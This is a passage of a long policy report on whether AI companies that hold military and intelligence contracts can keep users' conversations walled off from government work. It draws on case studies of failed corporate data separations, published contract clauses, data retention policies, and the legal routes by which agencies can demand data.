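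Having a separate company give the sensitive advice can work against impaired objectivity, as another case shows. The defense company ITT won a contract to advise the military on its use of radio frequencies, although ITT also made radio equipment that the advice might affect. A rival, Alion, complained, and in January 2006 the GAO agreed that the military had not examined the conflict properly. The military then worked out which tasks were affected and arranged for separate subcontractors, walled off from ITT, to do them. An ordinary firewall would have left those tasks with other ITT employees. The GAO accepted the new arrangement later that year.

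Congress wrote the three types into a law on contractors' conflicts of interest in December 2022, after the McKinsey investigation. Regulators proposed detailed rules in January 2025. That April, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the federal procurement code, keeping only provisions required by statute or essential to sound procurement. The rewrite can change the wording and procedures, but the 2022 law still requires regulators to address all three types.

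These rules also cover AI companies with defense contracts, but they exist to protect the government and competing bidders. A user who thinks her AI company is too close to an intelligence agency can't complain to the GAO.

### Conflicts of information and conflicts of loyalty

The procurement rules point to a distinction that matters for AI companies. A firm has a conflict of information when one part of it knows something that another part could misuse. It has a conflict of loyalty when the firm as a whole has a reason to favor one customer over another, whatever its employees know. PwC had both, so a barrier might have limited what its tax advisers learned from the Treasury, but the firm would still have been helping to write tax rules while selling advice on how to respond to them.

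An AI company could likewise stop its government side from opening any user's conversations and still have a conflict of loyalty. Its executives decide how long to store conversations, whether to encrypt them so that the company itself can't read them, and how hard to fight a questionable legal demand. An intelligence agency might prefer different decisions than users would. If the agency is also an important customer, the executives, who oversee both sides of the information barrier, have a reason to please it.

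The comparison with PwC is limited by differences in personal incentives as well as in the direction the secrets moved. Collins could use what he learned from the Treasury to win clients for his own practice, a reward that an AI company's engineers would mostly lack. Senior executives are more comparable to Collins, because their pay and shares may depend on both sides of the business. At KPMG, too, one of the people who misused a client's secrets was a senior executive.

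## Have technology companies kept the internal separations they promised?

Technology companies often promise to keep some personal data separate from the rest of the business, and an AI company would have to promise its users roughly the same thing. Of the six well-documented cases, three are purely commercial and three involve a state.

Things went wrong in three ways:

- **Leak:** information crosses a barrier that is still in force, as Optus's data did at KPMG Australia.
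- **Removal:** management decides to take the barrier down.
- **Secrecy:** so few people know about an activity that the staff who are supposed to catch problems can't do their jobs.

Access controls and logs help against leaks. They do much less against a removal, because the executives who order it also control the logs.

| Company | What it was supposed to keep apart or prevent | What went wrong |
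|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Other sellers' data and its own retail business | Alleged leak |
| TikTok | American users' data and its Chinese parent | Reported leaks |
| Facebook | WhatsApp accounts and Facebook accounts | Removal |
| DeepMind | Hospital records and Google | Removal of the corporate separation, with no known leak |
| Yahoo | Users' email and anyone without a right to read it | Secrecy |
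| Microsoft | Use of its cloud for mass surveillance | Secrecy |

### Amazon's rule about sellers' data

Amazon sells its own products on the same website where it hosts millions of other merchants. It can see which of their products sell well and could use that data to decide what to sell itself. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, told a congressional committee in July 2020 that Amazon had a policy against using data on individual sellers to help its own brands, but that he could not guarantee nobody had ever broken it. The merchants couldn't check whether Amazon followed the policy, because the records were on Amazon's systems.

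The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Amazon in July 2019, according to its *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022). Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public data usage by EU Commission* explains that the Commission's preliminary view was that Amazon used competing sellers' non-public data to favor its own products. In December 2022 Amazon promised to stop using such data for its retail business, and the Commission made the promise legally binding. The Commission then closed the case without a final finding on the allegation.

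The new promise is broader than the policy Bezos described, because it covers aggregate data as well as data on individual sellers. If one merchant makes 95 of every 100 sales of a product, the total is nearly the same as that merchant's own sales. Similarly, an AI company that promised never to share a user's conversations could, without breaking that promise, tell an agency what people in one small town had been asking about.

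### TikTok's Project Texas

TikTok tried to build a much more elaborate barrier. Chinese law requires its parent company, ByteDance, to cooperate with China's security services. American officials feared that ByteDance would hand over data on the more than 170 million people in the United States who used TikTok each month.

TikTok responded with Project Texas. BuzzFeed News' *Inside Project Texas, TikTok's Big Answer To US Lawmakers' China Fears* describes thousands of employees moving American users' data to US data centers and restricting access from abroad. A new American team would control the data, but at the time it still reported to executives in China.

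In January 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok staff were bypassing the barrier. Several employees described sending data to other parts of the company and to ByteDance outside the official channels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese parent company still accessing US TikTok user data and tweaking algorithm*. Social Media Today quotes the Journal as reporting that managers sometimes told them to do this. TikTok had repeatedly denied sharing the data.

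TikTok's staff used Lark, an internal messaging and office system, to talk to ByteDance's engineers in China. In court filings that July, the Justice Department said staff had sent sensitive data about American users over Lark, and that some of it ended up on Chinese servers (Fortune, 2024). Someone who pastes a user's record into a chat to get help with a bug has moved it across the barrier, even if the engineer who receives it has no access to the database. An AI company whose two sides share a messaging system would have the same problem.

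Some of these transfers may have happened before TikTok had built much of the barrier. Its policy team wrote on X that the secure environment for American data had been finished in January 2023. When Fortune (2024) asked about TikTok's conflicting dates, a spokesperson said that only the infrastructure had been ready by then and that the company was still isolating the data inside it, but gave no completion date. For at least 15 months, then, an outsider who read that the environment was complete could easily have thought the data was already isolated.

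TikTok also offered the US government a formal agreement based on these measures. Its own witnesses acknowledged that ByteDance would keep access to some protected data through "limited access protocols", and that the American team could send it other data, called "Excepted Data". They argued that TikTok could not compete if it stopped sharing data with the global business. This may well have been true, but it also gave TikTok a commercial reason to let data cross the barrier.

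The government rejected the agreement, and in 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2024), upheld the law that December. It cited, among other evidence, a disclosure by former employees that the subsidiary running TikTok in the United States had "approved sending U.S. data to China several times". If that is accurate, the people responsible for keeping the data separate approved the transfers rather than failing to prevent them.

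The ruling is not strong evidence of how much data crossed the barrier, because the judges largely deferred to the government on national security and the government's case didn't depend on proving a particular leak. Officials said they lacked the visibility and resources to monitor TikTok's promises and didn't trust ByteDance to keep them. An individual user has very little chance of checking a barrier that a government felt unable to check, even with years to negotiate and access to the company's plans.

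In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American data. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX took 15% each, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The venture has a majority-American board and promises that outside experts will audit and certify its data protection.

The venture grew out of the team that Project Texas created, and its chief executive and security chief both came from that team. Oracle still holds the data, and Fortune (2026) observed that the arrangement closely resembles the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. TikTok's global business still manages advertising and e-commerce in the United States, which presumably requires some information about users. The biggest change is who can give orders to the people guarding the data.

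It is too early to say whether that has worked. In July 2026 the government lifted its ban on TikTok on official devices, a decision that a senator called "deeply concerning" (Combs, 2026). The venture's security chief had agreed to appear before a House committee in August, but the company pulled out. Kommersant (2026), citing The Information, says the committee has now scheduled a session with TikTok for December 15 on Chinese influence over the algorithm and the protection of Americans' data.

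### Facebook and WhatsApp

Nobody had to sneak data past a barrier at Facebook, because the company changed its own rules.

When Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, an obvious worry was that it would combine the two services' data about each person. Facebook told the Commission twice, in its application and in answer to a question, that it couldn't reliably match the two sets of accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The purpose was advertising and marketing, according to a comment republished by York University.

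The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) concluded that automatically matching Facebook and WhatsApp accounts had already been possible in 2014, and that Facebook's staff knew it. Facebook acknowledged breaking the rules. The Commission fined Facebook for giving it misleading information, not for linking the accounts, and left its approval of the purchase in place. It had already decided that the deal would not harm competition even if matching were possible.

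Facebook had told the Commission what it was unable to do, which is not strictly a promise about what it would not do. The difference matters to anyone relying on such a statement, because an engineer with access to both databases could have tested the claim in 2014, but no test can show what a company will decide two years later. The Commission had the power to demand information, but it learned of the problem after WhatsApp publicly announced the new terms.

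If an AI company says its government side "cannot" see users' conversations, a user who relies on that statement should therefore ask whether the software makes access impossible or the company has only made a decision that somebody could reverse.

### DeepMind's hospital records

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, came closer to keeping its word. It built Streams, an app that uses records from British public hospitals to alert staff to patients who need attention. In 2016, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman promised that patients' records would not be connected to Google accounts or other Google products.

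In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the Streams team. Critics said this broke the promise. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, the legal scholar Julia Powles called it "sleight of hand" for Google to process the data itself while saying it would not associate the data with Google products. Her objection had merit because Streams was about to become a Google product. Computer Weekly reported DeepMind's reply that the data would stay "strictly separate" from Google's other projects and that audits would continue.

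Management removed the corporate separation, but the data seems to have stayed separate, at least at first. The Royal Free, the hospital trust that had tested Streams, said in Digital Health's *Royal Free* that DeepMind was still processing its data in the same way and that this would not change without the trust's consent. The data was stored in a British data center that had passed the health service's audits.

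Unlike WhatsApp's users, the hospitals had contracts they could refuse to move to Google. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* reports that Yeovil District Hospital chose not to transfer, although it said this was because it didn't need the app. DeepMind Health also had an outside review panel, whose annual report covered data governance and security (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018).

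The reassurance is encouraging, but it came from a hospital with its own reputation to protect. Britain's data protection regulator had already found that the original deal, which gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients, broke the law, according to DOTmed. The hospital had agreed to that deal even though patients depended on it to guard their records. DeepMind admitted it had underestimated how complex the rules on patient data were. Contracts and audits help most when the organization responsible for enforcing them has the same interests as the people whose data is held.

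### Yahoo's email scanning

Yahoo's case is the closest to what a user of an AI assistant might fear, because the company searched private messages for contents that an American intelligence agency wanted.

Reuters first reported in October 2016, in *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions*, that Yahoo's lawyers had received a classified directive in 2015 to search all incoming email for a particular string of characters. Reuters cited two former Yahoo employees and a third person who knew about the events. Yahoo had fought an earlier surveillance demand and lost. This time its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and other executives decided to comply, partly because they expected to lose again.

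Yahoo had a security team that protected users' email. Marissa Mayer, the chief executive, and Ron Bell, the general counsel, bypassed it and asked the engineers who ran the email service to write a program that would copy matching messages and store them for someone to retrieve remotely. The security team found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had broken in.

The security team's monitoring worked to the extent that the team noticed unauthorized-looking software reading users' mail. But the team had no power to stop something the chief executive had approved. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages, a flaw the security team might have caught if anyone had asked it to review the program.

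Users had no way to find out about the program. Yahoo's transparency report on government data requests appears to have left it out, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, though the directive's secrecy may have given Yahoo little choice. Reuters reported the program about 17 months after the security team discovered it, and Stamos didn't mention the problem when he publicly announced his new job at Facebook.

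Yahoo first responded that it was "a law abiding company". It then called the story misleading and said that the scanning described in it did not exist on Yahoo's systems, which left open whether it had existed in 2015. The privacy association IAPP noted that others also questioned the story's accuracy. Reuters never established whether Yahoo had handed over any messages. But in December, Reuters added details that fit its original account. Reuters' *Yahoo Email Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy* (2016) attributes the order to the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. People familiar with the matter said the search was for a digital signature used by one person or a small team working for a foreign government.

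If the account is right, a barrier between ordinary employees would have made no difference, because the lawyers received the order and the people who carried it out already ran the email system.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its cloud service, Azure, for mass surveillance of civilians. This promise is a use restriction, not an information barrier, but it is relevant because secrecy made it hard for Microsoft to find out whether a military customer was complying.

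In May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that a review had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry was breaking the company's terms. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, but it warned that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

On August 6 The Guardian reported, with two Israeli publications, that the Israeli military's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The system let officers collect and play back millions of calls a day. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli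 defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, and had shut off some of the ministry's storage and AI services. He thanked The Guardian because its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft had promised its customers that it wouldn't read their files, and it says it never opened the ministry's, even when doing so would have been convenient. Keeping that promise meant that Microsoft couldn't directly check its other promise, that nobody would use Azure for mass surveillance. An AI company would have the same difficulty if it let an agency run its models where the company couldn't see the results.

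Still, confidentiality only partly excuses the first review. Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents, were enough for the second review to find evidence once The Guardian had made precise allegations. Microsoft may not have known where to look, or some of the people it asked may not have told it.

Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft worried that some staff at its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Sources said the inquiry looked at whether staff had felt torn between the company and the military after the October 7, 2023 attacks.

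The head of the Israeli business has since left, along with several other managers. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, doesn't mention these departures, but it promises to review how the company oversees employees who hold security clearances from certain foreign governments. Clearances can undermine an internal safeguard even when everyone is honest, because an employee may have a legal duty not to tell a manager what a customer is doing.

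The shutdown probably did little to protect the people whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded. The unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduces this reporting.

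### What six cases can't tell us

These cases can't show whether technology companies usually break such promises. They are well documented because something went wrong or because critics thought it had. When a barrier works, journalists have nothing to report. Five public failures could come from ten promised separations or from a thousand.

Some failures also never become public, so the true rate could be higher than the known cases suggest as well as lower. The Yahoo story depended on former employees willing to talk about a classified order, and the Microsoft story on sources outside the company. Outsiders probably miss the most failures when the separations involve intelligence agencies, since people who know about a failure may break the law by revealing it.

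Some companies may look worse than others only because they have disclosed more. Microsoft investigated twice, published its findings and withdrew services, so the public record contains much more to criticize. The EFF, a digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon with similar questions about their human rights promises, but neither gave a substantive answer.

Separations that held are hard to find for the same reason. The best candidates are DeepMind's handling of hospital data and Microsoft's refusal to read its customer's files, but the evidence for both comes largely from organizations that a failure would embarrass. We know about each only because of a controversy over something else.

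The cases are better evidence of how separations fail than of how often they do. At Facebook and Yahoo, top executives made the decision, and at TikTok, managers reportedly told staff to bypass the barrier. An AI company that designed its barrier only to stop curious or careless engineers would be unprepared for any of these failures.

Estimating a failure rate would require listing the separations that companies promised in a given year, before knowing how they turned out, and then checking every one. Economists could do something like this for the shekel market because the Bank of Israel already had records of the trades. The technology companies that made the promises hold most of the equivalent records themselves.

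## What separates the consumer and government sides of AI companies today?

OpenAI has published several clauses from its contract with the US military, and none mentions its users' conversations. Officials and reporters have described some terms of other companies' deals, and those terms also concern what a government may do with a model. An outsider has to piece together contracts, security rules and news reports to find out what separates the consumer and government sides.

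### Who has which contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic makes the assistant Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes of AI tools for uses from logistics to military intelligence, according to contract records that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit.

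The Pentagon then wanted the models on its classified networks. OpenAI agreed in late February 2026, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the companies were still finalizing the details, and that the Pentagon did not say what it was paying. In July, US Senator Warren (2026) complained that the only detail the Pentagon had given Congress about the contracts was that they permit all "lawful operational use".

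| Company | July 2025 agreement | 2026 deal for classified military networks | Work for the NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | The NSA uses its Mythos model |
| Google | Yes | Yes | The NSA has not said |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Would need a new agreement |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | The NSA has not said |

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon but has made its own arrangements. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. In May, officials said Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified contract for the NSA, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article. The contract would include a provision to keep the model from being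 used on Americans' data.

By August the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes this work and mentions carve-outs, but doesn't report whether the two sides had signed the contract.

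More deals seem likely. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to leading developers. Intelligence officials hope Anthropic's contract will make it easier to reach a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, has written that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

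OpenAI's statement that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services also doesn't cover the CIA, which is not part of the Pentagon. OpenAI works with foreign militaries too. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that the company helped NATO staff build and deploy AI agents in an exercise that November.

### Why the Pentagon distrusts Anthropic

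Anthropic has no deal for the military's classified networks because it asked for two exceptions to the Pentagon's lawful use of Claude. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* lists them as mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The White House chief of staff still let the NSA keep using Anthropic's model, partly because the newest versions of ChatGPT needed chips that the spy agencies didn't have.

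The Pentagon argued in court that it couldn't rely on a company that might "pull the plug at any time", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) puts it. Anthropic disputed that it had this kind of control over its models.

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the government had issued two designations under different laws, which allowed two courts to reach opposite results. In August 2026 the California court overturned one, calling the government's record "slim". On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

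The government therefore worries that the supplier could access its systems, while users worry about government access to the supplier's. Easing one worry can make the other worse. If a company can monitor and update the model an agency uses, it has some chance of noticing abuse, but the agency has to trust the company. If the company can't monitor or update the model, it can't see what the agency is doing with it, as Microsoft couldn't see what Unit 8200 was doing.

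### What the clauses forbid

The main surveillance clause OpenAI has published bars the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's AI system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". A second clause clarifies that the ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data the government has bought.

Both clauses restrict how the AI system may be used. Suppose an OpenAI employee gave a Pentagon official a printout of an American user's conversations, and the official read it. That would be a serious leak, but it wouldn't break either clause, because nobody had used the AI system to monitor anyone. The reported carve-out in Anthropic's NSA contract would likewise restrict which data the NSA may process with Anthropic's model, but not what Anthropic does with Claude users' conversations.

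OpenAI argues that its contract clauses are only one layer of protection. It says the military reaches its models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that automatically flag certain kinds of use. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify independently that the military is respecting the company's limits. OpenAI employees with security clearances also stay involved, and the company could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it.

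This is a reasonable answer to the problem Microsoft had, if the classifiers work and someone at OpenAI can act on what they find. Critics doubt that anyone there can. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* points out that a limited number of engineers would oversee an organization with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. It also cites a CNBC report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the defense secretary would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

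The critics' other main objection is to the wording. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". When an agency targets a foreigner, it also collects the messages of Americans who write to that person, and the government calls this incidental rather than intentional. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance to use a model to compile dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't neutral, but the published clauses don't define surveillance.

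OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. The published text supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites the January 25, 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But it cites surveillance laws only by the year Congress first passed them, such as 1978 for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has amended many times. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later changes to the surveillance laws would apply.

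Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that only releasing the contract would clear up such questions. Mulligan replied to one worried member of the public that she was not obliged to share the contract's language.

Restrictions like these may also have little effect, since a clause that an agency accepts easily probably doesn't change much of what it planned to do. Officials told The New York Times that the spy agencies were comfortable with limits on surveilling Americans because the law already restricts them heavily. A contract can still add to the law, since it gives the company a reason to walk away that doesn't depend on a court.

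These terms give people outside the United States much less protection. "U.S. persons" broadly means American citizens and permanent residents. A ChatGPT user in Nairobi who is neither gets no protection from the clauses on domestic surveillance, and the NSA's purpose is to spy on foreigners abroad. The exception Anthropic requested and its reported NSA carve-out also protect Americans. The NSA's British counterparts have said that they too can use Mythos, through the UK's AI Security Institute.

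The companies argue that spying on foreign adversaries is a legitimate job that democracies need to do well. OpenAI says it wants "the people defending the United States to have the best tools". This is a serious argument for selling a model to the NSA, but not for giving the agency a foreign customer's conversations. A company could accept that argument and still promise never to hand over such conversations voluntarily. That promise would matter more to most of the world's users than any of the published clauses.

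In August 2026 OpenAI also announced a program, described in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, to give democratic oversight bodies training, tools and expertise. Better-informed overseers could make use restrictions easier to enforce. But the program is about how governments use AI, so it doesn't cover how OpenAI handles its users' conversations either.

### Stored conversations

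There is no public evidence that any of these companies has passed users' conversations to an intelligence agency through its government side, and little that any has built a barrier to prevent it. Most of the known separation exists to protect the government's secrets.

The strongest barrier is physical. Spy agencies run their classified models mainly on cloud networks operated by Amazon Web Services, in data centers separate from the ones that serve the public. The agencies design these networks never to connect to the public internet, so an analyst at a classified terminal can't simply log in to the database that holds ChatGPT's conversations.

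But this isolation is meant to stop secrets from leaving these networks, and outside data can still be brought in. Agencies use AI on the networks to search huge numbers of intercepted messages, all of which came from outside. They could load a file of users' conversations the same way if someone at the company gave it to them.

Unclassified work has less separation. Agencies short of chips can do some of their work on unclassified networks, which use the same internet and commercial data centers as the general public. OpenAI also sells federal agencies a version of its enterprise service that has passed the government's security review for cloud products. Software controls such as accounts, permissions and encryption keys presumably separate these government customers from private users. Such controls can work well, but their effectiveness depends on who has the passwords, as Virtu's customers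 learned.

A company that keeps conversations longer has more that could leak. Under its published policies as of late 2025, OpenAI normally deleted a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, and could train models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking Claude's personal users whether it could train on their conversations. It would keep conversations for up to five years if the user agreed, and normally for 30 days otherwise. These policies change often, so the current terms may differ.

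Anthropic's policy also allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if it had flagged them as breaking its rules. A company needs some record of abuse to catch repeat offenders. But the flagged conversations are likely to include the ones that would most interest an intelligence agency, such as questions about weapons or hacking.

### The people who review chats

Some employees read users' conversations as part of their job. AI companies look for people who use their assistants to plan violence, write malware or run scams, and software alone can't judge every case. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, employees could not read conversations by default, but designated safety staff could when they needed to enforce the company's rules. OpenAI let authorized staff and contractors read conversations for purposes that included investigating abuse.

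OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to hurt someone else, they send the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers decide that there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. It said then that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy.

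This is a deliberate exception to confidentiality, and most people would probably want a company to report a user who was about to attack a school. The risk to an information barrier is that the same team, or its findings, starts to serve a second purpose. For example, a reviewer who sees signs of a foreign hacking group might tell the police, the company's security staff, or colleagues who work with the NSA. A policy on violent threats doesn't settle whether the reviewer may tell the security staff or those colleagues.

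A bank would treat this as a wall-crossing. The company could require the reviewer to get approval from the compliance department, remove details that identify users, and record who receives the remaining information. AI companies may already do this, but the terms OpenAI has published for its military work don't describe such a procedure.

### Models

The Pentagon wants companies to adapt their models to its needs. Its 2025 agreements with all four companies anticipate "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas including intelligence analysis. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's engineers at the NSA customize Mythos for specific applications. OpenAI has a separate product for federal employees, ChatGPT Gov.

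An agency's AI model may share training data with the consumer version, even if it is customized or sold as a separate product. If a company trained a model on users' conversations and then adapted it for an agency, the adapted model could retain anything the original had memorized from those conversations. The company could eliminate this risk by giving agencies only models it had never trained on private conversations.

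The separation also depends on how an agency gets access to a model. Defense One notes that the NSA might use a model through a service the company controls, run a copy inside a government system, or receive it for security testing. A copy inside a government system works well for keeping the agency out of stored conversations because it provides no connection to the company's servers, but it doesn't change what the model has already learned. Access for testing could also grow, because a June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government qualifying models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

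Outsiders can't always tell what kind of model a company has agreed to supply. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected this language. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after Biddle's outlet had contacted OpenAI.

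OpenAI's account may well be right. But Biddle's outlet had asked specifically for final contracts and backed the request with a lawsuit, and it still couldn't tell which version was final. An ordinary user would have a much harder time checking a contract's privacy terms.

### Engineers, executives and directors

Some staff on the government side work inside the government. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, provides for company engineers to work alongside the military, including at the commands that direct operations. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA. It isn't clear whether they help with live hacking operations.

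These engineers could carry information across a barrier even if the databases on each side were not connected. Suppose an official asks an embedded engineer whether a certain email address belongs to a ChatGPT user. If the engineer's company account still has access to the consumer systems, he can find out in a minute. If the company removed that access when he joined the project, he would have to ask a colleague, who could refuse and report the request.

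The companies haven't said publicly which of these describes their embedded staff. The amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document. The documents released on Google and xAI contain no such section, though that may mean little because the government had not yet released the two companies' contracts for classified networks.

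OpenAI says that cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended, will also be "in the loop". This may improve oversight of how the military uses the models. But if the same researchers study ChatGPT's behavior using real conversations, they will routinely work on both sides of the barrier, as KPMG's forensic accountants did.

A separate subsidiary could limit the flow of information between the two sides, but only if it has its own staff, systems and managers. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* reports that OpenAI Public Sector LLC would carry out OpenAI's first Pentagon contract, mostly in the Washington area. But OpenAI describes the people it sends to the military simply as OpenAI engineers, so the subsidiary may be little more than the legal entity that signs the contract.

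Senior executives deal with both sides as part of their jobs. In April 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss the government's use of Mythos and the company's wider plans and security practices. Quartz notes that OpenAI hired a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy team and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board in 2024.

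None of this shows that an executive or director has looked at a user's conversation, and a board seat doesn't include access to the user database. A former NSA director may also know better than most people how to protect that database from foreign spies. The bigger concern is a conflict of loyalty, because these executives and directors make decisions for the whole company, such as how long to keep conversations. The company could still limit their access by requiring executives to follow the same approval and logging process as everyone else to see a user's data, and by having an outsider read the log.

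### The information-sharing clause

All four July 2025 agreements contain a provision on "information sharing", which Biddle describes as a two-way exchange of data and expertise. The Pentagon may give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy, briefings on how well their models perform, forecasts of the risks future models may pose, and case studies of how people use AI or might soon use it.

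Most of this list is what any large customer would want to know before building its operations around a new technology, and none of it requires access to users' conversations.

Two of the items could nevertheless draw on information from the consumer side. A case study of how people use AI might come from an interview with a willing business customer or from an analysis of millions of private conversations. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", and one way to learn how foreign hackers use AI is to watch them use the company's own products.

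Google could give the Pentagon a valuable briefing on how hackers use chatbots to write more convincing scam emails without reducing any ordinary user's privacy. But if the briefing included the account names and messages of suspected hackers, it might expose innocent students or security researchers. A well-designed barrier would therefore cover what companies tell the Pentagon in meetings as well as what they send in files, and would require every shared statistic to be based on a minimum number of users.

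### How users reacted

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement drew a strong public reaction, but the best-known measure of it is only an app ranking. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store during Anthropic's public dispute with the government.

The ranking suggests that many people downloaded Claude, but it doesn't show how many, or whether they stopped using ChatGPT. Some may have wanted to support Anthropic, and others may have first heard of Claude in the news. The ranking also leaves out people who use Android phones or live outside the United States, and a few days of downloads can't show whether anyone kept using Claude.

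OpenAI's response is better evidence that the criticism mattered. By March 2, three days after Altman announced the deal, the company had added the clauses on intentional surveillance and purchased data, along with the statement about the NSA. Altman called the original deal "definitely rushed". The additions didn't satisfy everyone, and on March 6 protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the Capitol.

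The criticism focused on what the military might do with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI responded with more use restrictions. If users had pressed as hard about who could read their conversations, the company might have published terms on that too.

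## Can an internal barrier withstand a government's legal powers?

An information barrier can't stop a legal order, because the order binds the whole company. If a judge signs a warrant for a user's ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI must produce what it holds, whichever department keeps it.

A barrier can still stop an agency from getting conversations informally, such as by asking a friendly engineer. The agency then has to use a formal power, so users' protection depends on what each power requires.

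### What can an American agency demand?

The last two routes in this table come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which has its own secret court.

| Route | Who approves it | What it reaches | May the company tell the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor, agency or grand jury, without a judge | Any user's account details, such as name, email address and payments | Yes, unless a law or court order forbids it |
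| Search warrant | A judge who finds probable cause | Any user's conversations and files | Yes, unless a law or court order forbids it |
| National security letter | The FBI itself | A subscriber's name, address, length of service and billing records | Usually not, until the FBI lifts the ban |
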